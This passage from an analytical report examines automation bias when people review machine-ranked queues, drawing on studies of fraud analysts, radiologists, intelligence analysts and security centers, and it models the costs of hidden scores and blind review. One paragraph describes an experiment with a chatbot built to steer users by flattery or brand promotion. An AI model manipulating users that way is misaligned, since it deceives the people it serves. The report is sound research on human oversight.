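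The correction was also unusually easy to accept, because it was a plain fact, the mistake was nobody's fault, and no colleague was watching. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the social side of reviewing, in which people may defend a position because others have seen it. A colleague's disagreement is an opinion rather than a corrected figure, so an analyst may have good reason to keep the first verdict. The veterinary radiologists described earlier changed very few of their findings after seeing the AI's output, which was closer to an opinion.

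Other people's opinions can also move reviewers too far. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented fellow reviewers, and studies of grant panels in which disagreement shrinks greatly after discussion. But a randomized trial at a large machine learning conference found no herding in reviewers' discussions. Given this mixed evidence, the Dutch police are sensible to have examiners discuss a disputed print only after each has recorded a separate analysis.

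### Europe's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act requires a second review when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on the identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for biometric systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for the whole group of high-risk uses that includes them.

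Separate verification need not be blind, because the article does not require an organization to hide the machine's score or the first person's conclusion from the second person. The law's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. That person has normally seen the candidate list and chosen the match.

In the face-matching experiment with labels described earlier, volunteers shown the label "same person" accepted 25% of the pairs that showed different people. Two such volunteers judging independently would both accept about 6% of those pairs, but if the second followed the first, the figure would stay at 25%. Either arrangement could comply with the rule. The article also requires designers to help users stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak defense.

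Because both people must confirm a match, the rule guards against wrong identifications but can't recover a true match that the first person dismissed. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when a two-person check is considered disproportionate under European or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the main users of these searches, so the safeguard may be missing where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

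## What do these designs cost, and why are they dropped?

Hiding scores, shuffling, interleaving and blind review all make analysts' work slower or less comfortable. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly outside intelligence work. There is much less evidence about how organizations respond, and the claim that they usually drop such designs is based on few records.

### Do people dislike having to think first?

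*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a widely cited experiment on user reaction, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people stop and think when making a decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in hospitals are older examples. In the experiment, 199 American crowd workers looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an answer with reasons, and it identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

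Three of the displays forced people to think:

- Decide first: people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Ask for advice: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Wait: a message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Two other displays showed the suggestion immediately, and a sixth had no AI. Each person used two displays, with 12 scored meals on each. The table combines displays of the same type and covers the first choice, which ingredient to remove. People gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

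| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
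| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but they undid less than half of the damage that wrong suggestions caused. On a stricter measure, which counted only people who copied both of the AI's choices, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

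Overall accuracy did not improve, because people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. By the formula for delayed disclosure given earlier, losing 5 points when the AI is right and gaining 19 when it is wrong raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 21% of the time. This AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

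In Buçinca and colleagues' study, average ratings of the forcing designs and of the displays that showed the AI at once differed significantly only on complexity. Their broader conclusion, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, rests on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted their display more did worse on the meals the AI got wrong. Differences between people could produce that pattern regardless of the design, since someone inclined to trust an AI will probably rate it highly and also follow it when it is wrong.

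People liked the display with no AI least and found the task hardest when using it. An agency may therefore lose more goodwill by hiding a score permanently than by showing it late.

The researchers also measured how much participants enjoy demanding thought, or their "need for cognition", and split them into two groups at the middle of the scale. The forcing designs cut over-reliance from 77% to 57% in the group that enjoyed it more. Over-reliance fell from 50% to 37% in the other group, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs may widen the gap between the two groups. But they tested each group separately, and a clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other does not show that the designs affected them differently. Both groups also got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9%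 to 26% in the second.

With the forcing designs, people who enjoyed hard thinking wanted to use the system less (3.44, down from 3.75) and trusted it less (3.56, down from 3.89), while the other group's ratings did not reliably change. If intelligence analysts tend to enjoy hard thinking, an agency could get both the larger benefit and stronger complaints.

Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist forcing designs, which would reduce adoption. Their study did not test this, since participants did about 15 minutes of paid work and could not turn the design off. In the experiment described earlier, most loan specialists who could choose their display wanted some AI, but 35 of the 149 chose none.

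### Does more effort bring more protection?

The 2021 experiment used a simulated AI, a low-stakes task and people with no training in that task. Newer experiments suggest that the kind of thinking a design prompts matters more than the amount of effort it requires.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI tools that plan a text before writing it. In their experiment, 214 people received a plan and a draft and had to decide whether the draft was ready to use. Before deciding, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

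The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both sets of questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. But users rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so an organization that chose a design by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

That mismatch is common. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 classroom study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, but actually learned more from active ones.

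Forcing designs can also fail outright. In 2026, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three of them with 373 participants, who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. None of the three reduced the influence of the bias, and people with a low need for cognition were particularly affected, according to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*. One possible reason is that the errors all leaned the same way. Anyone who stops to think can notice a single misread photograph of a meal, but a steady tendency to rate one kind of patient as dangerous may look like good judgment, especially to someone who partly shares it. Analysts would face the same problem if a triage model consistently ranked reports from one region too low.

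Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings by having 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without a warning, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not reliably different from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of the typed response, but it gives no reason to require one.

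Changing how an AI words its advice takes no effort from users. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided online whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

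A triage screen could do something similar by replacing "high priority" with a description such as "mentions a named airport". But a flag that doesn't influence people's judgment when the machine is wrong may also fail to influence it when the machine is right. An agency would have to test whether analysts still used correct flags.

### What hiding a score cost fraud analysts

Fraud review at an online retailer resembles a triage queue much more closely than a quiz about meals does. Software scores every purchase for risk, and professional analysts check the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three such analysts judge 200 real transactions without the model's score and then 200 others with it. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues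 (2022) repeated the comparison with the same three analysts and 500 new transactions in each condition. They kept the real rate of fraud among reviewed transactions, 15%, which the first experiment had raised to 50%.

| | 2021, no score | 2021, score shown | 2022, no score | 2022, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per transaction | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
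| Frauds caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Legitimate purchases rejected | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |

Hiding the score added 15 seconds per transaction in the first experiment and 28 in the second. Over 200 reports, that would come to 50 or 93 minutes.

Most of the second figure is senior colleagues' time. In the 2022 experiment, analysts could pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, and Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten minutes for each one passed on. Analysts did this for 5.9% of transactions without the score and 2.2% with it. Those ten-minute additions account for about 35 of the 79 seconds per transaction without the score and 13 of the 51 with it, leaving roughly 44 and 38 seconds of the analysts' own time. Hiding the score therefore added about six seconds per transaction for analysts and about 22 for their senior colleagues. An agency that measures only how fast its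 queue analysts work would miss most of the added time.

Practice may explain part of the remaining difference, because analysts in both experiments did all the transactions without scores first.

The two experiments had opposite results on accuracy. In 2021, analysts did better without the score. Jesus and colleagues count the gap as significant, but by a lenient standard, since chance alone would produce one this large about 8% of the time. With the score, the analysts were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing on a sample that was half fraudulent. In 2022, analysts did better with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the artificial fraud rate in the first experiment may have misled analysts who were used to seeing far less fraud.

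Even the 2022 improvement is less impressive than it looks. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, approving all of them would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with or without the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore relied on a measure of revenue lost through wrong decisions, which weighs a missed fraud more heavily than a rejected customer. Analysts lost 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the score, they rejected fewer legitimate purchases but caught no more fraud.

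The share of frauds caught matters most to an agency worried about missed reports, but the experiment measured it imprecisely. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the margin of error on the difference between conditions is around 16 percentage points. The score could have made analysts noticeably better or worse at catching fraud without the experiment detecting it.

The analysts' confidence again rose more than their results improved. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score and 24% with it. When the screen also showed one of three standard kinds of explanation for the score, they were sure of 27% to 36%. But the explanations slowed them down and made no measurable difference to their decisions.

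### A second look at a lung scan

Radiologists have used software to find nodules, small growths that can be early cancers, in two ways that match the designs in this field. When the software is a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan alone, then sees the software's marks and revises the findings, as in delayed disclosure. When it is a concurrent reader, the marks are visible from the start.

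*Pricing and cost-saving potential for deep-learning computer-aided lung nodule detection software* (Du, Greuter and colleagues, 2023) collected published reading times. Only one of the studies, from Taiwan, timed all three ways of reading a scan. Radiologists took 156 seconds per scan without software, 124 when the marks were visible from the start and 197 when they saw the marks only on a second look. In an Italian study, a second look raised the average from 296 to 329 seconds.

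A second look therefore added 11% to 26% to the reading time. On the invented queue, where 200 reports take ten hours, that would add about one to two and a half hours. This probably overestimates the extra time for a triage score, because a radiologist must go back through the scan to check each mark, while an analyst has only one number to consider.

Estimates of the time saved by showing marks at once vary more. Du and colleagues report an average saving of 77 seconds, but their average times with and without the software, 118 and 162 seconds, differ by only 44 seconds.

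*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, gives even less certain estimates. A second look added 78 seconds on average across three studies, and showing the marks from the start saved 11 seconds across two. The margin of error on the first figure runs from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added, and the second figure is too imprecise to be useful. The studies also date from 2010 to 2022, so some tested software much weaker than today's. Better software would produce fewer false marks to check, which should make the second look shorter.

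The extra time can improve detection. In three studies that Singh and colleagues pooled, readers found about 14 more of every hundred nodules with the software's help than without it. In four of five studies, they also raised more false alarms. Neither result shows that a second look is better than seeing the marks from the start, since both arrangements helped. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found faster reading and only minimally poorer performance when the marks were visible from the start.

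The veterinary radiologists described earlier took practically no longer when they judged first, but that was because they barely took a second look. If that holds more widely, a manager who finds that delayed disclosure adds no time should check whether analysts are using the score at all.

Hiding a colleague's findings can also take more time. In a British lung screening trial, four radiologists read some scans independently and others with radiographers, specially trained imaging staff, as concurrent readers. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* reports that the radiologists' average times ranged from 7.0 to 12.4 minutes for independent reading and from 6.2 to 8.6 minutes for concurrent reading. One radiologist saved nearly four minutes per scan with concurrent reading, and another saved six seconds. The radiologists reported their own times, and not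 for every scan. In the Dutch breast screening result, blinding the second reader added no extra readings, but this doesn't show whether each blind reading takes longer.

### Counting minutes but not mistakes

Du and colleagues estimate that a second reading adds 33 to 41 seconds per scan. At about €196 an hour for an American radiologist, that costs around €2, before the price of the software. They conclude that second reading does not save money in lung cancer screening.

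Du and colleagues' calculation had to give this result because they assumed that the software changes only the time radiologists take, not the accuracy of their reports. A second look is meant to catch what the first one missed, so the calculation includes the cost of second reading but leaves out its benefit. They acknowledge that second reading can find missed nodules and say that this was outside the scope of their study.

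Even showing the marks at once cost more than the time it saved was worth, based on British figures that suggested a charge of €5.9 to €8.8 per scan. The time saved was worth €4.2 in the United States, €2.7 in Britain and €1.0 in Poland, where radiologists earn much less. If the real saving is 44 seconds instead of 77, the American figure falls to about €2.4.

A hospital that buys software to save time thus has a clear reason to choose immediate display over a second look, as does an agency that buys triage software to clear a backlog. The reason is well documented, but it doesn't show that hospitals act on it. Neither the European guide nor Du and colleagues describe a hospital that bought software for second reading and then let its radiologists look at the marks first.

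### What organizations have recorded

The documented cases from earlier sections are few, and most concern delay or partial use instead of abandonment.

| Design | What happened | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second reading of mammograms, Netherlands | Full blinding was not routine until screening went digital | Too complex for everyday practice |
| Opposite reading orders for mammograms, England | Staff departed from the trial's plan for 13% of women, against 7% with the same order | Readers left the order on the screen, and some complained about reversing the paperwork |
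| Panel of three for disputed fingerprint matches, Dutch police | Units on the case often skip it | Not worth the labor when other prints have already identified the person |
| Hidden scores and shuffled candidate lists, Dutch police | Still under consideration in 2023 | Experts want research on examiners' results and daily work first |
| Separate verification by two people, European Union | Postponed to December 2027 for biometric systems | Technical standards were late |

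No organization in these cases adopted a hidden score or a shuffled queue to prevent anchoring and later withdrew it. Labor and practical difficulty explain the first three cases. User dislike appears only in the second, as a complaint about paperwork.

Forensic laboratories have been slow to change how they show candidate lists. Dror and Wertheim published their experiment on the position effect in 2011. Twelve years later, the Dutch police hid most case details from their examiners but still showed them both rank and score. The FBI adopted its linear approach to fingerprint comparison after the Mayfield error had embarrassed it publicly and led to an official inquiry. This suggests that a visible mistake can lead an organization to change its procedures despite the drawbacks, though one case can't show that a scandal is necessary.

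Organizations can also adopt these designs for reasons unrelated to anchoring. Deputies in Washington County, Oregon, stopped seeing confidence scores on face searches, but their office never presented this as a defense against anchoring. If the office had later restored the scores, a list of abandoned defenses might wrongly have included this case.

Nobody knows how often organizations drop these designs. There are few records of it, but that doesn't show that the designs survive, because organizations rarely publish changes to the default settings on an employee's screen, and intelligence agencies have more reason than most to keep quiet.

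### Plausible reasons without records

Several explanations fit the measured costs, though no organization has given them as its reason.

Managers may drop these designs because they see the slowdown at once but hardly ever see the benefit. If hiding the score adds 15 seconds to each report, as it did for the fraud analysts in 2021, analysts who used to open 200 reports in ten hours would open about 185, and the drop would appear in the first day's count. The benefit would be an occasional relevant report that they would otherwise have dismissed. Managers would have no count of these, since analysts seldom learn which dismissed reports mattered.

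Performance measures make the problem worse. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they tried to be both fast and correct, and in their normal work others judge them on both. Someone whose speed counts toward an appraisal will look for ways around a step that slows them down. With delayed disclosure, the easiest way is to type any first judgment, reveal the score and only then think about the case. The agency's record of independent judgments would then look complete but be worthless.

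Fear of blame may also lead agencies to drop score hiding. If analysts dismiss a report without seeing that the machine scored it at 95, and an attack follows, the agency will have to explain why it hid the score. Hiding scores should keep analysts from dismissing a real threat because the machine scored it at 20, but that mistake is easier to defend because the agency can point to the score.

A design can also lose its effect without anyone deciding to drop it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research that found people grow used to warnings they see repeatedly, although changing how a warning looks slows this down. Most experiments on forcing designs last less than an hour. An analyst who has clicked through the same prompt 10,000 times might respond very differently from a participant who has seen it 12 times. No experiment described here followed people long enough to find out.

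### Is ranking itself a safety measure?

When more reports arrive than anyone can read, there is a strong argument for leaving the ranked queue alone. Suppose 1,000 new reports like those in the invented queue arrive every day, and analysts have time for 200. If they worked in order of arrival, they would read four relevant reports a day on average, and by the end of the tenth day they would only just have finished the second day's reports. With the ranking, they would read 16 relevant reports a day, all on the day of arrival.

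Anchoring would have to be extreme to cancel that advantage. Even if analysts dismissed every relevant report ranked between 101 and 200 because of its position, they would still have the 12 in the top 100, three times as many as without a ranking. On this view, a design that slows analysts down or takes the ranking away risks a proven benefit to fix a smaller problem.

The argument is sound, and it is a strong reason not to shuffle all 1,000 reports or fill much of the queue with random ones. But it depends on using the ranking to choose which 200 reports analysts open. It doesn't justify showing them the scores while they judge, since shuffled blocks with the scores hidden contain the same 200 reports.

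The extra time is a more serious objection, since a slower analyst with a backlog leaves more reports unread. Few agencies have the figures to tell whether better judgments make up for those unread reports. A backlog also makes anchoring worse. The pathology experts described earlier relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds per image, so an agency is likely to need a defense most when it is short of time to use one.

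Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only on the few decisions where they are likely to improve the result, for example where the AI is unsure. This would save time, but analysts could infer the machine's confidence from the extra step, as they could if scores were hidden only on uncertain reports. The software could make this harder by also adding the step to some randomly chosen reports, but that would save less time.

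Organizations with large volumes already let software decide most cases instead of only ranking them. At the retailer in the fraud experiments, the model automatically approved 82.1% of transactions and rejected 3.2%, although the company also sent some of these to analysts under its own rules. Hiding the score from analysts would not have changed those automatic decisions.

Du and colleagues estimate that software which cleared normal lung scans without a radiologist would save between 64 and 100 seconds per scan, compared with their average saving of 77 seconds for showing the marks at once. No study had timed this use of the software, and the estimate assumes that it could safely clear 80% of the scans without nodules. They also warn that software trained only to find nodules might clear a scan that shows another disease. A triage model has the same weakness. It speeds up the search for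 the kinds of report its training covered, but when there is a backlog, an unfamiliar kind of threat may stay below the cutoff and go unread.

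## What would work in an intelligence queue?

Most of the evidence comes from work that differs from intelligence triage in ways that affect all four designs. A mammogram reader finishes a batch of a few dozen cases and judges each one separately, and the screening program later learns which women had cancer. An intelligence queue refills while the analyst reads it. Very few reports matter, and the analyst may never learn which ones did. Some reports lose their value within hours, and others mean little until someone reads them with another report.

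### How analysts read when there is too much

The closest study of analysts under these conditions is old. In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, work on a question outside their specialties. The analysts had to explain why Europe's Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in 1996, and what followed. Each had three to four hours and a database of about 2,000 documents, which they could search by keyword and sort by relevance or date. They thought aloud as they worked, then gave a spoken briefing.

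Each analyst narrowed the search until the list looked manageable, at 22 to 419 documents, then opened 4 to 29 of them, choosing by title and date. The researchers had picked out nine documents as especially informative, but no analyst opened more than five of them or realized what they had missed.

Two analysts' sessions were unusable. Of the other eight, half based their briefings at least partly on the most informative documents:

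| Average per analyst | Relied on some of the best documents | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 10.5 years | 11 years |
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents read | 22 | 7 |
| Wrong statements in the briefing | 0 | 1.5 |

Patterson and colleagues examined nine other explanations for the gap and concluded that the first group had been more persistent. That group averaged less time per document, about 3.6 minutes against 4.6 for the others, although these figures include searching and note-taking. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason to be wary of any design that makes each report take longer under a fixed deadline, because analysts would open fewer reports.

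Time pressure also weakened the analysts' own safeguards. They normally confirm a claim in independent sources, but they did little of this during the task and said they tend to skip it at work when busy. One stopped after seven documents because the remaining titles suggested that nobody would disagree. The last document he had opened contradicted his account of why the rocket swerved, but he gave no sign of noticing.

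This study shows how much analysts can lose by never opening a document, which is also the larger loss in the invented queue. It can't show rank anchoring because it involved no machine score. Deadlines can make some kind of ranking unavoidable. One analyst described being asked to report everything known about a country's command structure within 24 hours. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he thought he could scan 15,000 in a day.

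### Experiments on analysts

A few experiments have tested ways to reduce bias in analysts' judgments, and the more promising ones showed analysts more information instead of hiding some. Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, gave naval analysts a hypothesis and eight pieces of evidence, each rated for how strongly it supported the hypothesis. The analysts tended to select too much supporting evidence, but a graphical layout of all the evidence reduced the imbalance.

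In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 people redirected simulated surveillance assets with help from software that was right 80% of the time. When the software was right, they covered more ground than they did without it, but they did worse when it failed. They recovered part of that loss when the display also showed the conditions that affect the software's reliability. A triage screen could likewise note, for instance, that the model was trained on few reports in a given language. This would help an analyst decide when to distrust a score, which hiding every score can't do.

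Fendley and Narayanan (2012), in *Decision Aiding to Overcome Biases in Object Identification*, report that a decision aid built to counter biases in image analysis made people faster and more accurate and improved their record on false positives. These gains don't show that the aid reduced their biases, because it may have helped them in other ways.

Procedures that sound sensible can also fail. Many agencies teach "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst fills in a grid of hypotheses and evidence and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In a randomized trial reported in 2018 and 2019, David Mandel, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues trained half of 50 analysts in the method. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their probability estimates may have been worse.

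Agencies have little to guide them in deciding how to display a machine's confidence. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) covers how to communicate the uncertainty in intelligence produced with AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work, which drew on seven months of research across British agencies and departments (Tsolova, 2024, *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI*). But its audience is senior government decision-makers, who read assessments after triage is over.

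An earlier report from the same research center did cover triage. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, it found that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on their working environment. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) concludes that it remains unclear how analysts use the uncertainty estimates of large AI models, or how much the estimates affect their trust. An agency that wants to know how its analysts respond to a score will therefore have to measure it.

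### Security operations centers

The closest working analogue is the security operations center, where analysts check alerts about possible computer intrusions. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that large organizations can receive 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. Glas, Kersten and colleagues note in *T1GER* (2026) that most alerts are harmless and that first-line analysts often leave within a year. This turnover matters for anchoring because the least experienced experts in the pathology experiment described earlier relied on the machine most.

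These centers are moving toward more ranking. Microsoft's system sorts the queue by default, and Freitas and colleagues compared its top ten incidents with the ten that the older severity labels would have put first. The lists agreed on about 80% of places. Where they differed, analysts were 56% more likely to open the details of an incident chosen by the new system than one chosen by the severity labels. But analysts saw the queue in the new system's order, and the severity list was only calculated afterward. The incidents unique to the severity list sat lower on the screen, so position may explain some of the 56% difference.

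Hiding the reasons for a score might also reduce goodwill. All 17 customers who answered Microsoft's survey said that the factors shown beside the score helped them understand it.

The security company Sophos goes further and lets software close alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts, from analysts' past decisions, whether they would investigate an alert. In six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them unread.

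Sophos also runs a form of interleaving. The software sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, with an equal share for each category so that common kinds don't crowd out rare ones. The company uses the sample to keep the model from learning from its own decisions and to estimate how often it is wrong. Its estimated false negative rate is 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. This shows that a business under heavy time pressure will spend analysts' time on interleaving as a measuring tool, but not that the sample makes analysts more independent. If the sampled alerts appear with their scores, analysts can recognize them by their low numbers.

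The Sophos screen gives each alert a score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it, such as how often analysts investigated similar alerts. The score therefore partly reflects colleagues' earlier decisions, so a second reviewer who sees it isn't fully blind to them, even if the screen hides the first reviewer's conclusion.

Mistakes do less harm in security work than they would in intelligence, for two reasons. Customers report most mislabeled alerts, usually in time for Sophos to correct them before it retrains the model. And in all but two cases over the six months, the attack behind a wrongly closed alert also set off other alerts that the model handled correctly. Nobody tells an intelligence agency that it has wrongly dismissed a report, and one tip may be the only warning it gets.

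Security analysts' mistakes don't all come from the ranking, either. For *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed five junior analysts at a commercial center through 400 investigations. Real attacks were so rare that the researchers planted ten, which produced 22 of the 200 alerts in the study. The analysts often relied on assumptions and skipped relevant evidence, and each worked differently.

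The researchers then built a tool around a fixed order of questions: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, what related alerts exist, how the affected machine has behaved, and what evidence there is of an attack. Four other analysts tried the tool, and on the critical alerts it helped them gather more of the relevant information in fewer steps. A tool that saves effort is more likely to stay in use than one that adds it, but analysts may still abandon it. Another team found that security centers stopped using the tools it had built for them once its study ended.

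### How much better must judgments get?

In the invented queue, a slower design has to make up for the reports analysts would no longer have time to read. Suppose judging each report before seeing its score adds 30% to review time, slightly less than the slowdown among the fraud analysts who worked without a score in 2021. In the ten hours that 200 reports now take, analysts would read about 154. The software would have to select the top 154 before shuffling them, because analysts who stopped partway through a shuffled 200 would leave more high-scoring reports unread.

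The top 154 reports include about 14 relevant ones instead of 16. If analysts now recognize 80% of the relevant reports they open, they find 12.8 of the 16. To find as many among 14, they would have to recognize about 91%.

| Extra time per report | Reports read | Relevant reports among them | Recognition needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 182 | 15.1 | 85% |
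| 20% | 167 | 14.5 | 88% |
| 30% | 154 | 14.0 | 91% |
| 50% | 133 | 13.3 | 97% |

Beyond about 65% extra time, even perfect recognition would not make up for the unread reports.

Whether an 11-point gain is plausible depends on how much harm the ranking does. Assume that it does none in the top 100, where analysts recognize 80% of the relevant reports, and that judging first would restore recognition to 80% everywhere else. Analysts who judge first then find 11.2 reports (80% of 14). Analysts who see the ranking find 9.6 in the top 100, so judging first is better only if they find fewer than 1.6 of the 4 relevant reports in the second 100. The ranking would have to cut recognition there by more than half, from 80% to below 40%. In the face-matching experiment with labels, a discouraging label lowered correct matches only from 70% to 66%. Position may have a stronger effect than a label, as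 the fingerprint experiment suggests, but no evidence so far suggests that it cuts recognition by half.

Recognition can improve by that much for other reasons. Kersten and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which following their fixed order of questions raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%, which would take an analyst from 80% accuracy to 91%. However, the gain came from a better way of reading alerts, and it covered harmless alerts as well as real attacks. A checklist that slowed analysts down would also have to pass the test in the table.

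Fewer false alarms could also justify the slower design. Analysts who recognize 80% under either design lose 1.6 finds by judging first. If the agency values one find as much as avoiding nine false alarms, they would have to raise about 14 fewer false alarms to make up for that loss. Reading fewer reports already removes about 5 of the 20 false alarms, so better judgment would have to cut the remaining 15 to about 6.

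If relevant reports were ten times rarer but spread over the ranks in the same proportions, analysts would still need to recognize 91% to break even. But the agency would need ten times as many queues to find out whether they did.

### Applying a design to part of the queue

An agency could ask analysts to judge every fifth report before seeing its score. The average report would then take 6% longer, so analysts would read about 189 reports and see 15.4 relevant ones, about 0.6 fewer than without this step.

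This gives up little, but it is no better as a defense. Only about three of the relevant reports would benefit, and analysts would have to recognize 95% of those to make up for the reports they no longer reach. It is more useful as a continuous experiment on the agency's own staff. If the software chooses the fifth at random and presents it as a separate shuffled batch without scores, any systematic difference in how analysts treat reports of the same rank must come from the display. The software should vary the time of day at which the batch appears, so that fatigue doesn't distort the comparison.

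The agency can make this comparison without knowing which reports mattered. On the earlier assumptions, analysts who ignore rank forward about 14% of the reports below rank 100. After 50 queues, the agency would have about 890 blind verdicts on such reports and 3,550 ordinary ones, enough to detect a gap of about three percentage points. If analysts differed greatly from one another, only a larger gap would be detectable. If analysts forwarded 14% of the reports blind and 8% with the ranking visible, the agency would know that rank was swaying them, but not which verdicts were better.

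The table compares this sample with other designs. Each row assumes the same ten hours of work and recognition of 80%.

| Design | Reports read | Relevant reports met | Found | Recognition needed to match the ordinary queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sorted queue | 200 | 16 | 12.8 | 80% |
| Judge first on every report | 154 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 91% |
| Judge first on every fifth report | 189 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 83% |
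| Shuffled blocks of 50 with score bands | 200 | 16 | 12.8 | 80% |
| Ten unmarked random reports among the 200 | 200 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 82% |
| Blind second reading of five serious cases | 195 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 81% |

Shuffled blocks have no downside as long as analysts finish each block and the bands don't slow them down. The loan specialists described earlier were slightly faster with a simple flag than with an exact score. If those conditions hold, even a small improvement in judgment would be a net gain, so shuffled blocks are the easiest design to justify when the evidence of anchoring is weak.

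Random reports fit well into the judge-first batch, where no report shows a score. In blocks with score bands, the software would have to give them a false band or leave the band blank, which would reveal them. In the judge-first batch, the score that appears after the analyst's judgment also corrects the analyst's estimate, which prevents pointless follow-ups on random reports. With ten random reports in that batch, analysts would see about 15 relevant reports, one fewer than now, but the agency would learn how much rank sways its analysts and, slowly, what the model misses.

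### Where a second reading pays

A second reading competes with first readings for the same hours, so an agency can compare what each brings in. If analysts recognize 80% of relevant reports and their errors are independent, 100 extra readings would yield:

- about 4 finds from unopened reports ranked 181–200
- about 2.4 finds from a blind second look at reports dismissed from the top 100
- about 0.4 finds from unopened reports below rank 200

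An agency with a spare hour should reread dismissed reports from the top of the list before reading further down, but it shouldn't skip the last 20 reports to make time for rereading. Rereading has less of an advantage over reading further down if some reports are hard for everyone.

For serious cases, the aim is usually to prevent a wrong action. Suppose five of the 33 reports that analysts forward would each lead to a search or an arrest. On average, three of these are false alarms. A second analyst working blind would object to nearly all the false alarms, but in about four queues out of ten would also object to one of the two real cases. An objection should therefore send the report to a third analyst, as in English breast screening, rather than close the case.

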